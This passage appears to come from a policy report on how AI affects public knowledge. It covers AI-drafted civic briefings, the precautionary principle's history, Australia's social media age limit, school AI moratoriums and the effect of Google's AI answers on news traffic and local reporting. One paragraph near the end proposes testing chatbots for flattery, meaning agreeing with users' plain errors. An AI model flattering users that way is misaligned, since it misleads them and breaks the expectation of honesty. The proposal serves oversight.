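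AI can narrow the discussion at later stages too. Staff may ask a chatbot to draft the briefing, experts may use one to prepare their evidence, and members may consult one at home, as the 77 people in the GM Nation? groups consulted newspapers and websites. Some remedies for flooding also increase the risk of narrowing. A platform that promotes statements with support across groups will tend to bury an unfamiliar idea, because few people will vote for something they have never considered.

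Some of the damage is avoidable. Organisers can ask members to write down their own concerns before seeing any briefing, much as the British organisers held workshops before settling the terms of their debate. They can invite witnesses who do not share the usual framing, such as planners from abroad or historians of the city, and let members call their own witnesses. They can write the briefing without AI, or at least compare it with papers from before 2022. The panel can publish minority reports, so that the record includes even questions that only one member thought worth asking.

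A city could also test how much the briefing matters by drawing two panels from the same list of volunteers, giving one an AI-drafted briefing and the other one written by people chosen for their different views, and comparing the remedies they propose. If both panels proposed equally few remedies, the narrowing probably happened before they met, and a better briefing could not repair it. Even if a panel of fifty people learned a great deal and thought hard about housing and jobs, several hundred thousand other residents would go on reading the same traffic paper.

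## What has precaution achieved, and does it suit harms to knowledge?

A city could stop using chatbots to draft its public documents while a citizens' panel deliberates. Governments have applied this kind of precaution to chemicals, crops and nuclear power for decades, and some have recently begun to apply it to what children see and learn on screens.

### Weak and strong versions

The precautionary principle emerged in German law in the 1970s and entered EU law through the Maastricht Treaty. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) notes that it has no universally accepted definition. Versions differ mainly in how much scientific uncertainty should prompt officials to act.

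Governments adopted a weak version of the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration. When there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, they should not postpone cost-effective measures because they lack full scientific certainty. This removes one excuse for inaction but requires little else. Strong versions reverse the burden of proof. Under the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners drafted in 1998, whoever proposes an activity has to prove that it is safe. A city that followed the weak version could limit its use of chatbots without proof that they narrow debate, but under the strong version it could not use them without proof that they don't.

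The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) falls between the two. Under it, officials should evaluate the science as fully as they can before acting. Their measures should be proportionate to the level of protection they want, consistent with measures already taken in similar cases, and based on the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. Officials must review these provisional measures as the science develops and decide who has to produce the missing evidence. Consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, but EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, explains that a precautionary measure can require the producer to prove the absence of danger. Officials must decide this case by case.

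EU lawmakers have not always followed this guidance. Garnett and Parsons's *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* found that legislators applied the principle inconsistently, while courts more reliably asked for plausible evidence of a hazard.

### Warnings that proved right

In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, thought the safety data inadequate and kept asking for more. By the time the company gave up, doctors elsewhere had found that the drug caused severe limb defects in babies. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but very few in the United States. Kelsey did not know about the birth defects when she first refused to approve the drug. She could delay it because the law already required the company to show that its drug was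 safe.

Most of the evidence for precaution comes from cases where nobody took precautions. The European Environment Agency collected fourteen of them in *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), including asbestos. In 1898, the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that asbestos dust was harming workers, but Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. According to a Dutch estimate in the study, a ban in 1965, when the link with a cancer called mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have spared about 34,000 victims.

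*Twelve late lessons*, the concluding chapter of the European Environment Agency's study, recommends long-term monitoring, attention to what workers and local people know, and looking for blind spots in the science. These practices would also help an AI regulator, but not in deciding which warnings to believe. The editors chose cases in which the warnings were mostly right, so the study cannot show how often warnings are wrong.

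The agency tried to fill that gap in its second study, in 2013. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* examined 88 cases that critics of precaution had called false alarms. In most of them, the risk was real, scientists had not yet settled whether it was, or governments had never regulated it. Only four were genuine false alarms: the American campaign against swine flu in 1976, warnings about the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and the response to a disease of maize. The swine flu campaign vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and the vaccine probably caused several hundred cases of a nerve disorder that can paralyse.

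Only four of the 88 cases that critics cited held up, which weakens the common argument that precaution often misfires. But four out of 88 is not an error rate for precaution, because the 88 include only cases that critics complained about, and a useful product that a cautious regulator kept off the market may have left nobody to complain. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* blames resistance to the principle on vested interests and on scientists who demand very strong evidence. Those explanations omit the possibility that precaution itself does harm.

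### What precaution has cost

An earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in March 2011, and within fourteen months all of Japan's reactors had stopped. Utilities burned imported fossil fuels instead, so electricity became more expensive. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, compared regions where prices rose by different amounts. They found that people used less electricity where it cost more and that more of them died in very cold weather. Their estimate is 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with about 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country was affected equally, the national total would be

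1,280 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 4,600 deaths.

A brief by the same economists for the Cato Institute (2020), an American free-market think tank, gives 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around the plant and a projected 130 from radiation. On these figures, the shutdown killed more than three times as many people as the accident.

That comparison is less damning than it looks. Japan closed its reactors to prevent another accident, so the relevant figure is the expected harm from accidents that might have happened, which nobody knows. The government could also have protected poor households from the price rise. The paper, later given the more neutral title *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, still shows that a precaution can kill people whom officials never considered. Unlike a strong version of the principle, the Commission's guidance would have required the government to count the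 costs of closure before deciding.

The European Union has also lost two major precaution cases at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In the late 1980s it banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada complained. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the EU because it had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment. The EU kept the ban, and the United States put 100% tariffs on about $117 million worth of European goods a year.

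In the second case, on genetically modified crops, a WTO panel found in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay by halting approvals between 1999 and 2003, and that six member states had no valid basis for their own bans. WTO rules allow provisional restrictions when there is too little evidence to assess a risk, provided the government looks for more. But the EU's own scientists had already assessed these crops, so the member states could not claim that exception.

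Neither ruling established that the products were safe. The EU lost because trade law accepts precaution only as a response to gaps in the evidence, and many Europeans objected to the crops for other reasons, such as the mistrust of companies voiced in Britain's GM Nation? debate. The EU's 2015 law avoids the problem by letting countries cite grounds such as land use and the economic effects on farmers. The legal defeats show what can happen when officials treat a dispute about values as only a gap in the science.

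### Sunstein's objection and Stirling's reply

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong precaution, which requires governments to avoid any activity that might do serious harm, forbids every option, including doing nothing. It would have barred Japan both from running its reactors, which risked another accident, and from closing them, which exposed people to cold. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and neglect others. A meltdown, for example, is easier to picture than a pensioner turning down the heating. He accepts weak versions of the principle and special caution about catastrophes.

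The forty cities face the same difficulty. Chatbots might narrow public debate, but without them the traffic papers might be late or so badly written that fewer residents read them. A council that wanted to avoid any risk to public knowledge would have to rule out both using chatbots and giving them up.

In the *EMBO Reports* article that also sets out the grid of risk and ignorance, Stirling replies that precaution is a way of investigating before deciding, and that critics mistake it for a rule that picks the decision. Officials look at more kinds of harm, compare the proposed product with alternatives, and ask who benefits from the doubt. They may still approve the product. Stirling adds that conventional risk assessment can be arbitrary too, because respectable studies of the same technology can give enormously different results depending on their assumptions.

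Treating precaution as a method of inquiry answers the charge of incoherence, but a council that follows it faithfully must still decide whether to use the chatbot next week. For that it needs another rule, and the most useful one is to prefer the mistake that is easier to undo. That rule works only if the council can tell afterwards that it made a mistake.

### Australia's minimum age for social media

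Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, considers ten services to be covered, including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. Companies risk fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and their parents face no penalty. Researchers at the University of Newcastle and elsewhere connect the law to precautionary thinking in public health. *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence that social media harms adolescents as mostly correlational, often weak, and dependent on what a child sees and does.

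The regulator surveyed parents and children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and again about three months later. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) and Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026), a news report on the same data, give these results:

| Measure | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
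| Children using social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who agreed that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents who did not know their child had used it in the past four weeks | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Half of the children who kept an account said the main reason was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Some activity moved to messaging services and online games. About two-thirds of children thought the law had made no difference to them.

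Barnes and colleagues found less change when they surveyed 408 adolescents and compared those just under 16 with those just over. This method, regression discontinuity, assumes that the two groups differ in little except whether the law applies to them. The groups showed no clear difference in daily use or time spent, and more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms.

But the study was much too small to rule out a moderate effect. Its planned sample of about 450 participants was enough to detect a difference of 45 percentage points in daily use. Because the required sample grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference to be detected, detecting a 10-point difference would take about twenty times as many people, or some 9,000. Daily use did fall from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds while rising from 80% to 89% among those over 16. These figures suggest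 some effect, although the sample came largely from families who volunteered.

The Australian government has defended the law by comparing it with a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison is fair for enforcement, since some teenagers drink despite the law and few people conclude that governments should repeal it. It fits the harm less well, because social media, unlike alcohol, can also inform people. Barnes and colleagues list access to information, educational content and supportive communities among its benefits. Children can still watch some public content without an account, but they cannot post or reply. In late 2025, two 15-year-olds backed by a campaign group, and separately the platform Reddit, challenged the law in Australia's High Court, arguing that it restricts political communication.

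More parents now do not know what their child is doing, which is itself a small epistemic harm. Children may be hiding their use, or parents may assume that the law has ended it. Either way, some families have lost the chance to talk about what the child sees there.

Australia has at least arranged to evaluate its social media law. The regulator's study will run for two years, and an independent review must begin within the same period. But the first results mostly cover accounts, habits, well-being and family life, so they do not show whether teenagers who leave social media end up knowing more or less about the world.

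### Limits on AI in schools

The two largest American school districts announced limits on generative AI on the same day, 2 September 2026. New York City barred students up to eighth grade (about age 13) from using it for one school year. The ban covers nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the city's public school students. Up to 50,000 high-school students can try five approved tools under a teacher's supervision, according to the New York City Mayor's Office in *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). They can use one of these, a mathematics coach that prompts them to explain their reasoning, for at most 20 minutes a week. The city made exceptions for students with disabilities and those learning English, and teachers may still use AI to plan lessons.

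Los Angeles went further, barring all of its roughly 378,000 students from using AI on district devices for one year (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). The decision surprised the school board and parents, according to LAist's *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026).

Zohran Mamdani, New York's mayor, justified the policy by saying he had yet to see a study, apart from company-sponsored research, showing that AI benefits younger pupils (New York City Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). This shifts the burden of proof to the seller, as strong precaution does. But he also called the moratorium "a finite one-year policy", and the city will publish a report on it with recommendations, which fits the Commission's conditions.

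The research is thin, as the mayor suggested, though it is growing. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford's AI Hub for Education, counts 52 papers that could establish cause and effect in a collection of 1,686, up from 20 in the previous review in March. Only five of the new studies of pupils took place in American schools. Large summaries of the wider literature report favorable results for AI, but Sawchuk's *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (2026) reports that these summaries are deeply flawed.

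The available evidence suggests that a tool's design matters a great deal. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* that pupils generally learned more when AI offered explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. The March review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* from Stanford's AI Hub for Education, found that pupils often do better while they have the AI, but that the gains can shrink or vanish when they take a test without it. The trial in Turkey by Bastani and colleagues showed the same pattern, and a version of the tool that gave hints largely removed the loss. That trial involved high-school students, whom New York allows to use AI, so the city imposed its strictest limit on younger pupils, for whom there is less direct evidence of harm. The limit is still defensible, because a child who never learns to read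 well loses more than a 16-year-old who gets worse at algebra.

Neither city will learn much from its moratorium unless it plans the evaluation carefully. A limit that covers every younger pupil at once leaves hardly any similar children in the same schools for comparison. *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (Chalkbeat, 2026) reports that New York officials admit to having little hard data on how much AI schools were using, so they also lack a good baseline. The high-school pilots would be easier to evaluate. If more classes applied than the city could accept, officials could choose among them by lottery and later give the accepted and rejected classes the same test without AI.

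School limits are legally easy to reverse. Both cities blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and softened their positions within eight months. Reversal may be politically harder this time, because parents and teachers campaigned for the new limits and Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition to any attempt to lift them.

### Why information is different from asbestos

Precaution is simplest when less exposure is plainly safer. Nobody benefits from breathing asbestos dust, and a regulator who bans asbestos too early wastes money on substitutes. Less exposure to information is not plainly safer, because someone who reads less may avoid a falsehood or miss a truth, and neither they nor a regulator can know beforehand which it will be.

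Precautionary limits on content also make it harder to review whether those limits are justified. Laboratories could keep studying asbestos after governments banned it, but a rule that keeps people from discussing a claim also suppresses the discussion that might show the rule to be mistaken. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that described Covid-19 as man-made. It stopped in May, when the origin of the virus again became a subject of serious debate. The policy lasted less than four months, so it was provisional in the Commission's sense, but lifting it did not restore the discussion it had prevented.

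Other limits on content last much longer. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham warned that comic books were turning American children into delinquents. After Senate hearings, publishers adopted a code that, among other things, required good to triumph over evil. Some followed it until 2011. In 2012 the researcher Carol Tilley reported that Wertham had altered and exaggerated case notes. The four false alarms that Hansen and Tickner counted were mistakes about physical danger, and a similar count of alarms about what people read or watch might give a different result.

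American free-speech law presumes the opposite. California banned the sale of violent video games to children, and argued that its legislature could act on competing studies without proving that the games cause aggression. The Supreme Court struck down the law in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), writing that "ambiguous proof will not suffice" because the state bears the risk of uncertainty. A government that limits speech must therefore provide the proof that a strong precautionary principle would demand from the speaker. The Court has since been more lenient toward laws restricting children's access to pornography, but the government would still bear the full burden of proof for a precautionary rule about political opinion.

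The risk governance scheme poses a further difficulty because it prescribes precaution for uncertain risks and discussion for ambiguous ones, and harms to knowledge can be either. Losing the ability to read or calculate unaided is mainly an uncertain risk, because almost everyone agrees that a ten-year-old should learn these skills. People disagree about whether older students need them, since those students may always have AI to help. Convergence of opinion is an ambiguous risk from the start. If a city bans chatbots from its public papers as a precaution to protect variety, it has already decided that variety matters more than clear writing or speed. Allowing chatbots implicitly makes the opposite judgement.

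### Steps that avoid the problem

Suppose a school district has to choose a policy for five years. The figures are invented for illustration. An AI tutor either raises each pupil's yearly score by 4 points or lowers it by 6, with equal chances. The average effect is then

0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 point a year.

Adopting the tutor everywhere for five years has an expected result of −5 points, and banning it gives 0. But the district could also try it with a tenth of pupils for one year, and then extend it to everyone if it helped or drop it if it didn't:

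first year: 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1 points

next four years: 0.5 × 4 years × 4 points = 8 points

The trial gives 7.9 points, far better than either certain option. It also meets Sunstein's objection in practice, because the district does not have to decide whether using the tutor or going without it is more dangerous. The calculation assumes that a year is long enough to reveal the effect, that pupils who lose ground can recover it, and that everyone accepts the test score. A trial of chatbots in city halls could measure how much more alike public papers became, but councillors would still disagree about whether that was a gain or a loss.

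The other way to avoid the problem is to limit how a product works rather than what people may say. The boundary between design and content is sometimes unclear, so a practical test is whether an official could check compliance without deciding which statements are true or which opinions are healthy.

| Step | What it limits | Must an official judge opinions? | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
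| Removing posts that make a disputed claim | Content | Yes | The rule can, the lost debate cannot |
| Minimum age for accounts | Access | No | Yes, by changing the law |
| One-year school moratorium | A school's own tools | No | It expires |
| Homework assistant that gives a hint before an answer | Design | No | Yes, by changing a setting |

The hint rule easily passes the test, as does a rule that keeps an assistant's long-term memory off until the user turns it on. The AI Act's ban on manipulative systems also targets a technique, although regulators must show that the technique has caused significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A rule that chatbots must give "balanced" answers fails because someone would have to decide what counts as balanced.

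Flattery is a good candidate for a limit of this kind. Software companies often give an update to a small share of users first and compare them with the rest. A regulator could require the comparison to include how often each version agrees with users who make plain errors in arithmetic or dates. If the new version agreed more often, the company would hold it back until it had fixed the cause. Officials could check the results without taking a political view, and if flattery proved harmless, they could drop the requirement without anyone having lost access to any facts.

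## How would these tools be combined for one harm?

Someone who searches Google for why a road is closed can now read the answer in a summary at the top of the results page, without opening the newspaper article that reported it. Google introduced these summaries, called AI Overviews, in May 2024. It also offers AI Mode, which replaces the list of links with a conversation. Visits to publishers' sites bring them advertising money and new subscribers. If the visits stop, newspapers may employ fewer reporters, and the forty cities may lose the people most likely to ask why so many jobs are so far from housing.

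Researchers can measure the loss of traffic. Its effect on reporting is uncertain, because traffic is only one of the things that determine how many reporters a newspaper employs. People also disagree about how many independent sources of news a society needs. A government that wanted to address all three parts of the problem would need a different tool for each.

### How much traffic AI answers take

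Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, paid 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks. For a random subset, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. Overviews appeared on about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw them clicked on an average of 0.38 unpaid results, 38% fewer than the 0.61 for people whose extension had removed them. On other searches the two groups clicked about equally often, which suggests that the summaries caused the difference. Participants were just as satisfied with their searches without the Overviews. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, gives later figures from the same experiment, which put the reduction at about 40%. Links inside the summaries supplied only about 7% of the clicks.

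The participants used desktop computers and visited all kinds of websites, so the result may not hold for news or for phones. Google also switches off Overviews for breaking news, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026).

Traffic to whole news sites has also fallen sharply, but for several reasons at once. Chartbeat, a company that tracks visits for thousands of publishers, found that page views from Google Search fell 34% in the year to December 2025 (Axios, *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines*, 2026). Visits to the top American news sites fell 30%, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026 (Flynn and Fischer, *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, 2026), but the starting month was that of a presidential election, when news sites are unusually busy.

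The experiment might account for half of Chartbeat's figure. Suppose that Overviews appear on 41% of the searches that lead to a news site and remove 40% of the clicks there, and that all searches would otherwise bring equally many clicks. The site then loses

0.41 × 0.40 ≈ 16%

of its search traffic. Some of that loss had already happened by December 2024, so the share of the later fall that Overviews explain may be smaller. It may also be larger if they take more clicks on phones. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that direct visits, which do not pass through a search engine, also declined after May 2024. Overviews cannot easily explain that.

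Results for single sites vary. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) compares English Wikipedia articles with their German and French versions before and after Overviews arrived. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites an effect of about 15% on English Wikipedia, while *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports a loss of about 5% in search referrals, by a measure that Google disputes. *Le Monde* says its audience has not dropped since Overviews reached France (Southern, 2026, *Le Monde Says AI Overviews Haven't Hurt Its Audience So Far*). But Google had not launched them there by March 2026, so the newspaper had at most about six months of experience with them.

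Chatbots have mattered less so far than AI answers in search. Only 1% of people surveyed by the Reuters Institute said AI is their main source of news.

### Dividing the work

As an illustration, suppose a country with 300 local councils asks its competition authority and its media regulator to deal with AI answers together. Alone, the competition authority would ask whether Google treats publishers fairly, and the media regulator would ask whether residents can still find out what their council is doing. The answers can differ, because publishers could win a better deal from Google and spend the money on celebrity news. The regulators therefore adopt both questions and divide the work as follows, with thresholds invented for the example.

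| | Traffic | Reporting | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of risk | Complex, mostly measurable | Uncertain | Ambiguous |
| Who frames it | Competition authority, with publishers and search companies | Media regulator, with reporters and councils | Parliament, after advice from a citizens' panel |
| Indicators | Clicks on news sites with and without AI answers | Reporters employed; council meetings that a reporter attends | Independent newsrooms covering each council |
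| Whose concerns | Small publishers; people who like quick answers | Residents who cannot afford a subscription | Readers of minority and local outlets |
| Tool | Compulsory data, opt-outs, reversible limits | Resilience measures | Structured discussion, then a vote in parliament |
| What triggers a review | AI answers cut news clicks by over 25% for six months | Attendance falls a fifth below its starting level | Five years pass, or an area is left with one newsroom |

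A trigger requires the regulators to hold a review but does not change the rule automatically, because the indicator might have moved for a harmless reason.

### Traffic and the British rules

In the illustration, the competition authority orders Google to withhold AI answers from a random 1% of users and report how often they and everyone else open news sites. Agarwal and Sen detected the effect with fewer than 400 people in each of their two main groups, so 1% of a country's searchers would be enough. Elections and changes in Google's ranking affect both groups, so the difference between them isolates the effect of the AI answers. If the review finds serious damage, the authority could order Google to switch AI answers off for all news searches for six months. Google can already do this for breaking news, and Agarwal and Sen's experiment suggests that users would lose little. However, officials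 would have to define "news", which the American broadcasting regulator avoided doing in its Diversity Index because it feared a constitutional challenge.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was the first major regulator to give publishers a formal say over Google's AI answers. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) requires Google to let publishers withhold their content from its generative AI, to clearly attribute the content it does use, and to give publishers data on how users respond to that content. Google may not rank a publisher's pages lower in ordinary search because the publisher opted out. Most of these duties took effect on 3 December 2026, and Google has three more months to let publishers withhold single pages (CMA, *Publisher conduct requirement*, 2026, short summary). The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) separately requires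 objective and non-discriminatory ranking, including in AI features.

The CMA's data duty covers clicks as well as impressions, which count how often a publisher's content appears on a screen. Google's first reports contained only impressions, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*. Even complete click data would not show how many more readers would have come without the summary, so the illustrative authority asks for a comparison group.

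An opt-out is also hard for a publisher to use alone. If ten newspapers cover the same council meeting and one opts out, Google can write its summary from the other nine, and the searcher still has no reason to click. The newspaper that opted out also loses the few visits that links in the summary would have brought. According to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, sites that opt out get no traffic from its AI features. If all ten opted out, Google would have little to summarise, but competitors that agree to withhold their content risk breaking competition law.

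Australia dealt with that difficulty in 2021 through its News Media Bargaining Code, which allows publishers to bargain as a group and lets the government send a platform to arbitration if it will not reach a deal. The threat of arbitration was enough to make Google and Facebook sign deals with many publishers. The code does not require publishers to spend the money on journalism, and its power depends on how much a platform needs news. Facebook's owner, Meta, announced in 2024 that it would not renew its deals. The government responded that December with a plan to charge large platforms that do not pay publishers. Google probably has less freedom to refuse deals, since its summaries need source material.

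Other authorities have moved more slowly. The European Commission opened a competition investigation in December 2025 into Google's use of online content for AI, and Radsch reports that Brazil and India are also examining Google's AI search. In the United States, a judge who had found that Google illegally monopolised search declined in September 2025 to make the company let publishers keep their content out of its AI products. The judge wrote that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it". No publisher had testified, and Agarwal and Sen's experiment did not begin until four months after the ruling.

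### Reporting and resilience

News companies have cut staff as their traffic fell. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* links Business Insider's 21% staff cut to a 55% fall in search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025. That fall started two years before AI Overviews existed, so they cannot be its only cause. Staff numbers also don't show which stories went unwritten.

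There is better evidence that losing a newspaper does damage. The economists Pengjie Gao, Chang Lee and Dermot Murphy found that American local governments paid roughly 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points more to borrow after a local newspaper closed. On a debt of $100 million, that is $50,000 to $110,000 a year. Lenders apparently trust officials less when nobody is watching them. But the study concerns newspapers that closed, and one that loses a sixth of its search visits may carry on much as before.

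The illustrative media regulator would therefore start by recording what reporters do. If each of the 300 councils meets monthly and the clerk notes whether a reporter came, the country gets 3,600 entries a year at almost no cost. The regulator should begin at once because a baseline is much harder to reconstruct later.

It can also act before the link with AI is proven, through resilience measures that help a society keep getting local news whatever is weakening the newspapers. Officials then do not have to settle how much of the damage Google caused. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and urge governments to reform their institutions. They expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on people and organisations than on the technology. If so, institutions should have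 time to adapt. The news business is a hard test of that view, since it lost a third of its Google search traffic in one year.

Britain already has a resilience measure of this kind. Since 2018 the BBC has paid for reporters, now about 165 of them, who work in local newsrooms, cover councils and share their stories with other news organisations. Councils are therefore still covered if a newspaper's advertising collapses. This shared coverage is much better than none, but it limits variety because many outlets publish the same reporter's account, which reflects one person's judgement of what mattered at a meeting.

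Publishers can also make themselves more resilient. *Le Monde* depends less on search because it has growing subscriptions and readers who come through its app. But a newspaper in a poor town may have few readers who could afford to pay. In the illustration, the regulator would fund shared reporters for three years in the 30 councils with the lowest attendance, and choose 15 of them by lottery to start a year early. If attendance and the number of published stories rose in those 15 but not in the others, the regulator would have good evidence that the funding worked.

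### Plurality

Suppose the recording shows that reporters attend most meetings, but that the number of towns with two competing newsrooms has halved. Whether that is a harm depends on what people want from news. Some would prefer one well-staffed newspaper to two that rewrite press releases. Others would say that a single newspaper, however good, can ignore a scandal involving its owner.

AI answers complicate the dispute because they may show each reader more sources while leaving fewer newsrooms to produce the news. About a third of people who use chatbots for news told the Reuters Institute they do so partly to combine stories from different outlets. A resident who used to read one newspaper might now see a summary drawn from four. If two of the four later close, the summaries will draw on fewer original reports, and the resident may not notice.

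A citizens' panel could discuss what minimum is worth paying for, and parliament could then choose a tool that does not require officials to judge opinions. Norway has used such a tool since 1969, giving grants to small local newspapers and to those that are not the largest in their area. Officials can base the grants on circulation figures.

Existing law covers this part of the problem worst. Since August 2025 the European Media Freedom Act has required member states to assess how media mergers affect pluralism, but no merger takes place when an AI answer replaces a visit to a publisher's site. The CMA's publisher rule serves fair dealing and trust and transparency, so the CMA can't use it to set a target for plurality. The rule also defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, which gives a recipe blog the same rights as a newspaper.

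### Planned adaptive regulation

Under planned adaptive regulation, a rule includes a review date, monitoring by officials until then, and money for research on questions lawmakers could not answer at the start. Most laws can be amended, but nobody is obliged to collect the evidence needed to amend them.

American air-quality standards have the longest record. Since 1977 Congress has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on common pollutants every five years, with advice from independent scientists. The limits on airborne particles show what this can achieve. In 1971 the EPA limited dust of almost any size. In 1987 it switched to particles up to 10 micrometres across, which people can inhale more deeply, and in 1997 it added a limit for fine particles, those up to 2.5 micrometres. Industry attacked the two large studies behind the 1997 limit. Congress paid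 for more research, and the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and vehicle makers jointly fund, arranged an independent reanalysis that confirmed the main findings in 2000. The EPA lowered its yearly limit for fine particles from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 12 in 2012 and to 9 in 2024.

The EPA changed both what it measured and how much pollution it allowed. A regulator of AI answers might likewise start by measuring clicks and find after five years that news coverage of local councils is a better measure.

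The schedule has not prevented delay. The EPA set a limit for lead in 1978 and did not revise it until 2008, after a court had ordered it to finish a review. The new limit was ten times stricter. Politics also affects the outcome. In 2020 the EPA kept its limits on particles although its own staff thought the evidence supported a stricter one, and in November 2025 it asked a court to strike down the stricter limit it had adopted in 2024. A compulsory review makes officials give public reasons that opponents can challenge, but it does not ensure that officials follow the science.

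Air-quality reviews also have a clear goal, because the law tells the EPA to protect health with an adequate margin of safety. The method therefore suits traffic and reporting better than plurality, where a review might find that the public has changed its mind even though the facts are the same.

The CMA's publisher rule has several of these features. Google must report on its compliance every six months in the first year and then normally once a year. The CMA will monitor how many publishers use the controls, what happens to their traffic, and what deals they reach with Google. It must keep the rule under review, and the developments it has said it will watch include AI agents, which could change how Google uses publishers' content. But its monitoring plan doesn't set a level of lost traffic at which it would have to act. Most of its indicators concern publishers' business, and none measures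 whether anyone still reports on councils.

### How the procedure could fail

The procedure could be too slow. In October 2025, the CMA gave Google the legal status that allows such rules. It decided on the rule in June 2026 and enforced most of it from December. Two weeks before the decision, Google announced that it would build AI agents further into search. News executives expect search traffic to fall by 43% over three years, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. A five-year review would come after that fall, so the illustrative triggers can start a review early. An early review would still need a deadline for completion, as the history of the lead limit suggests.

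The loudest parties could also dominate the process. The CMA's consultation drew detailed replies from Google, large newspaper groups, their trade associations and companies such as Yelp and Trainline. Axios reports that small publishers have lost the most traffic, but few of them employ anyone to answer a consultation, and readers who never found a story don't know what to complain about. Google also has influence outside the process, and has reportedly threatened to exclude from its trial AI deals any publishers that opt out (Tobitt, 2026, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*). A concern assessment that pays a random sample of residents and small publishers for their time would help, as long as officials commission it before the trade associations have set the agenda.

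Indicators could miss or misrepresent the harm. In Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use*, Stuart Forrest, who used to run audience development at the magazine publisher Bauer, said that very few publishers would opt out and that Google would then present this as proof that publishers are content. The CMA's plan to look for barriers that stop publishers from using the controls partly addresses this problem. Clicks could also mislead, because a newspaper can win them back with gossip while its council reporter's post stays vacant. Attendance at council meetings is harder to game, but reporters could turn up and write nothing. The illustrative regulator should therefore read a random sample of published stories each year and ask residents what they know about their council's latest decisions.

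Cost is an obvious objection, but it is hard to weigh. Google told the CMA that its reporting duties were burdensome and disproportionate. The CMA kept most of them but declined publishers' request for an independent audit at the start, so it will rely heavily on Google's own account. The 1% comparison would be cheap for a company that tests its products on users every day, but smaller search companies might struggle with it, and the rule should exempt them. Shared reporters cost far more than monitoring. At £50,000 each, one for every council in the illustration would cost £15 million a year. A parliament with a tight budget might prefer to keep funding only the monitoring, which would document the loss of local reporting but not prevent it.
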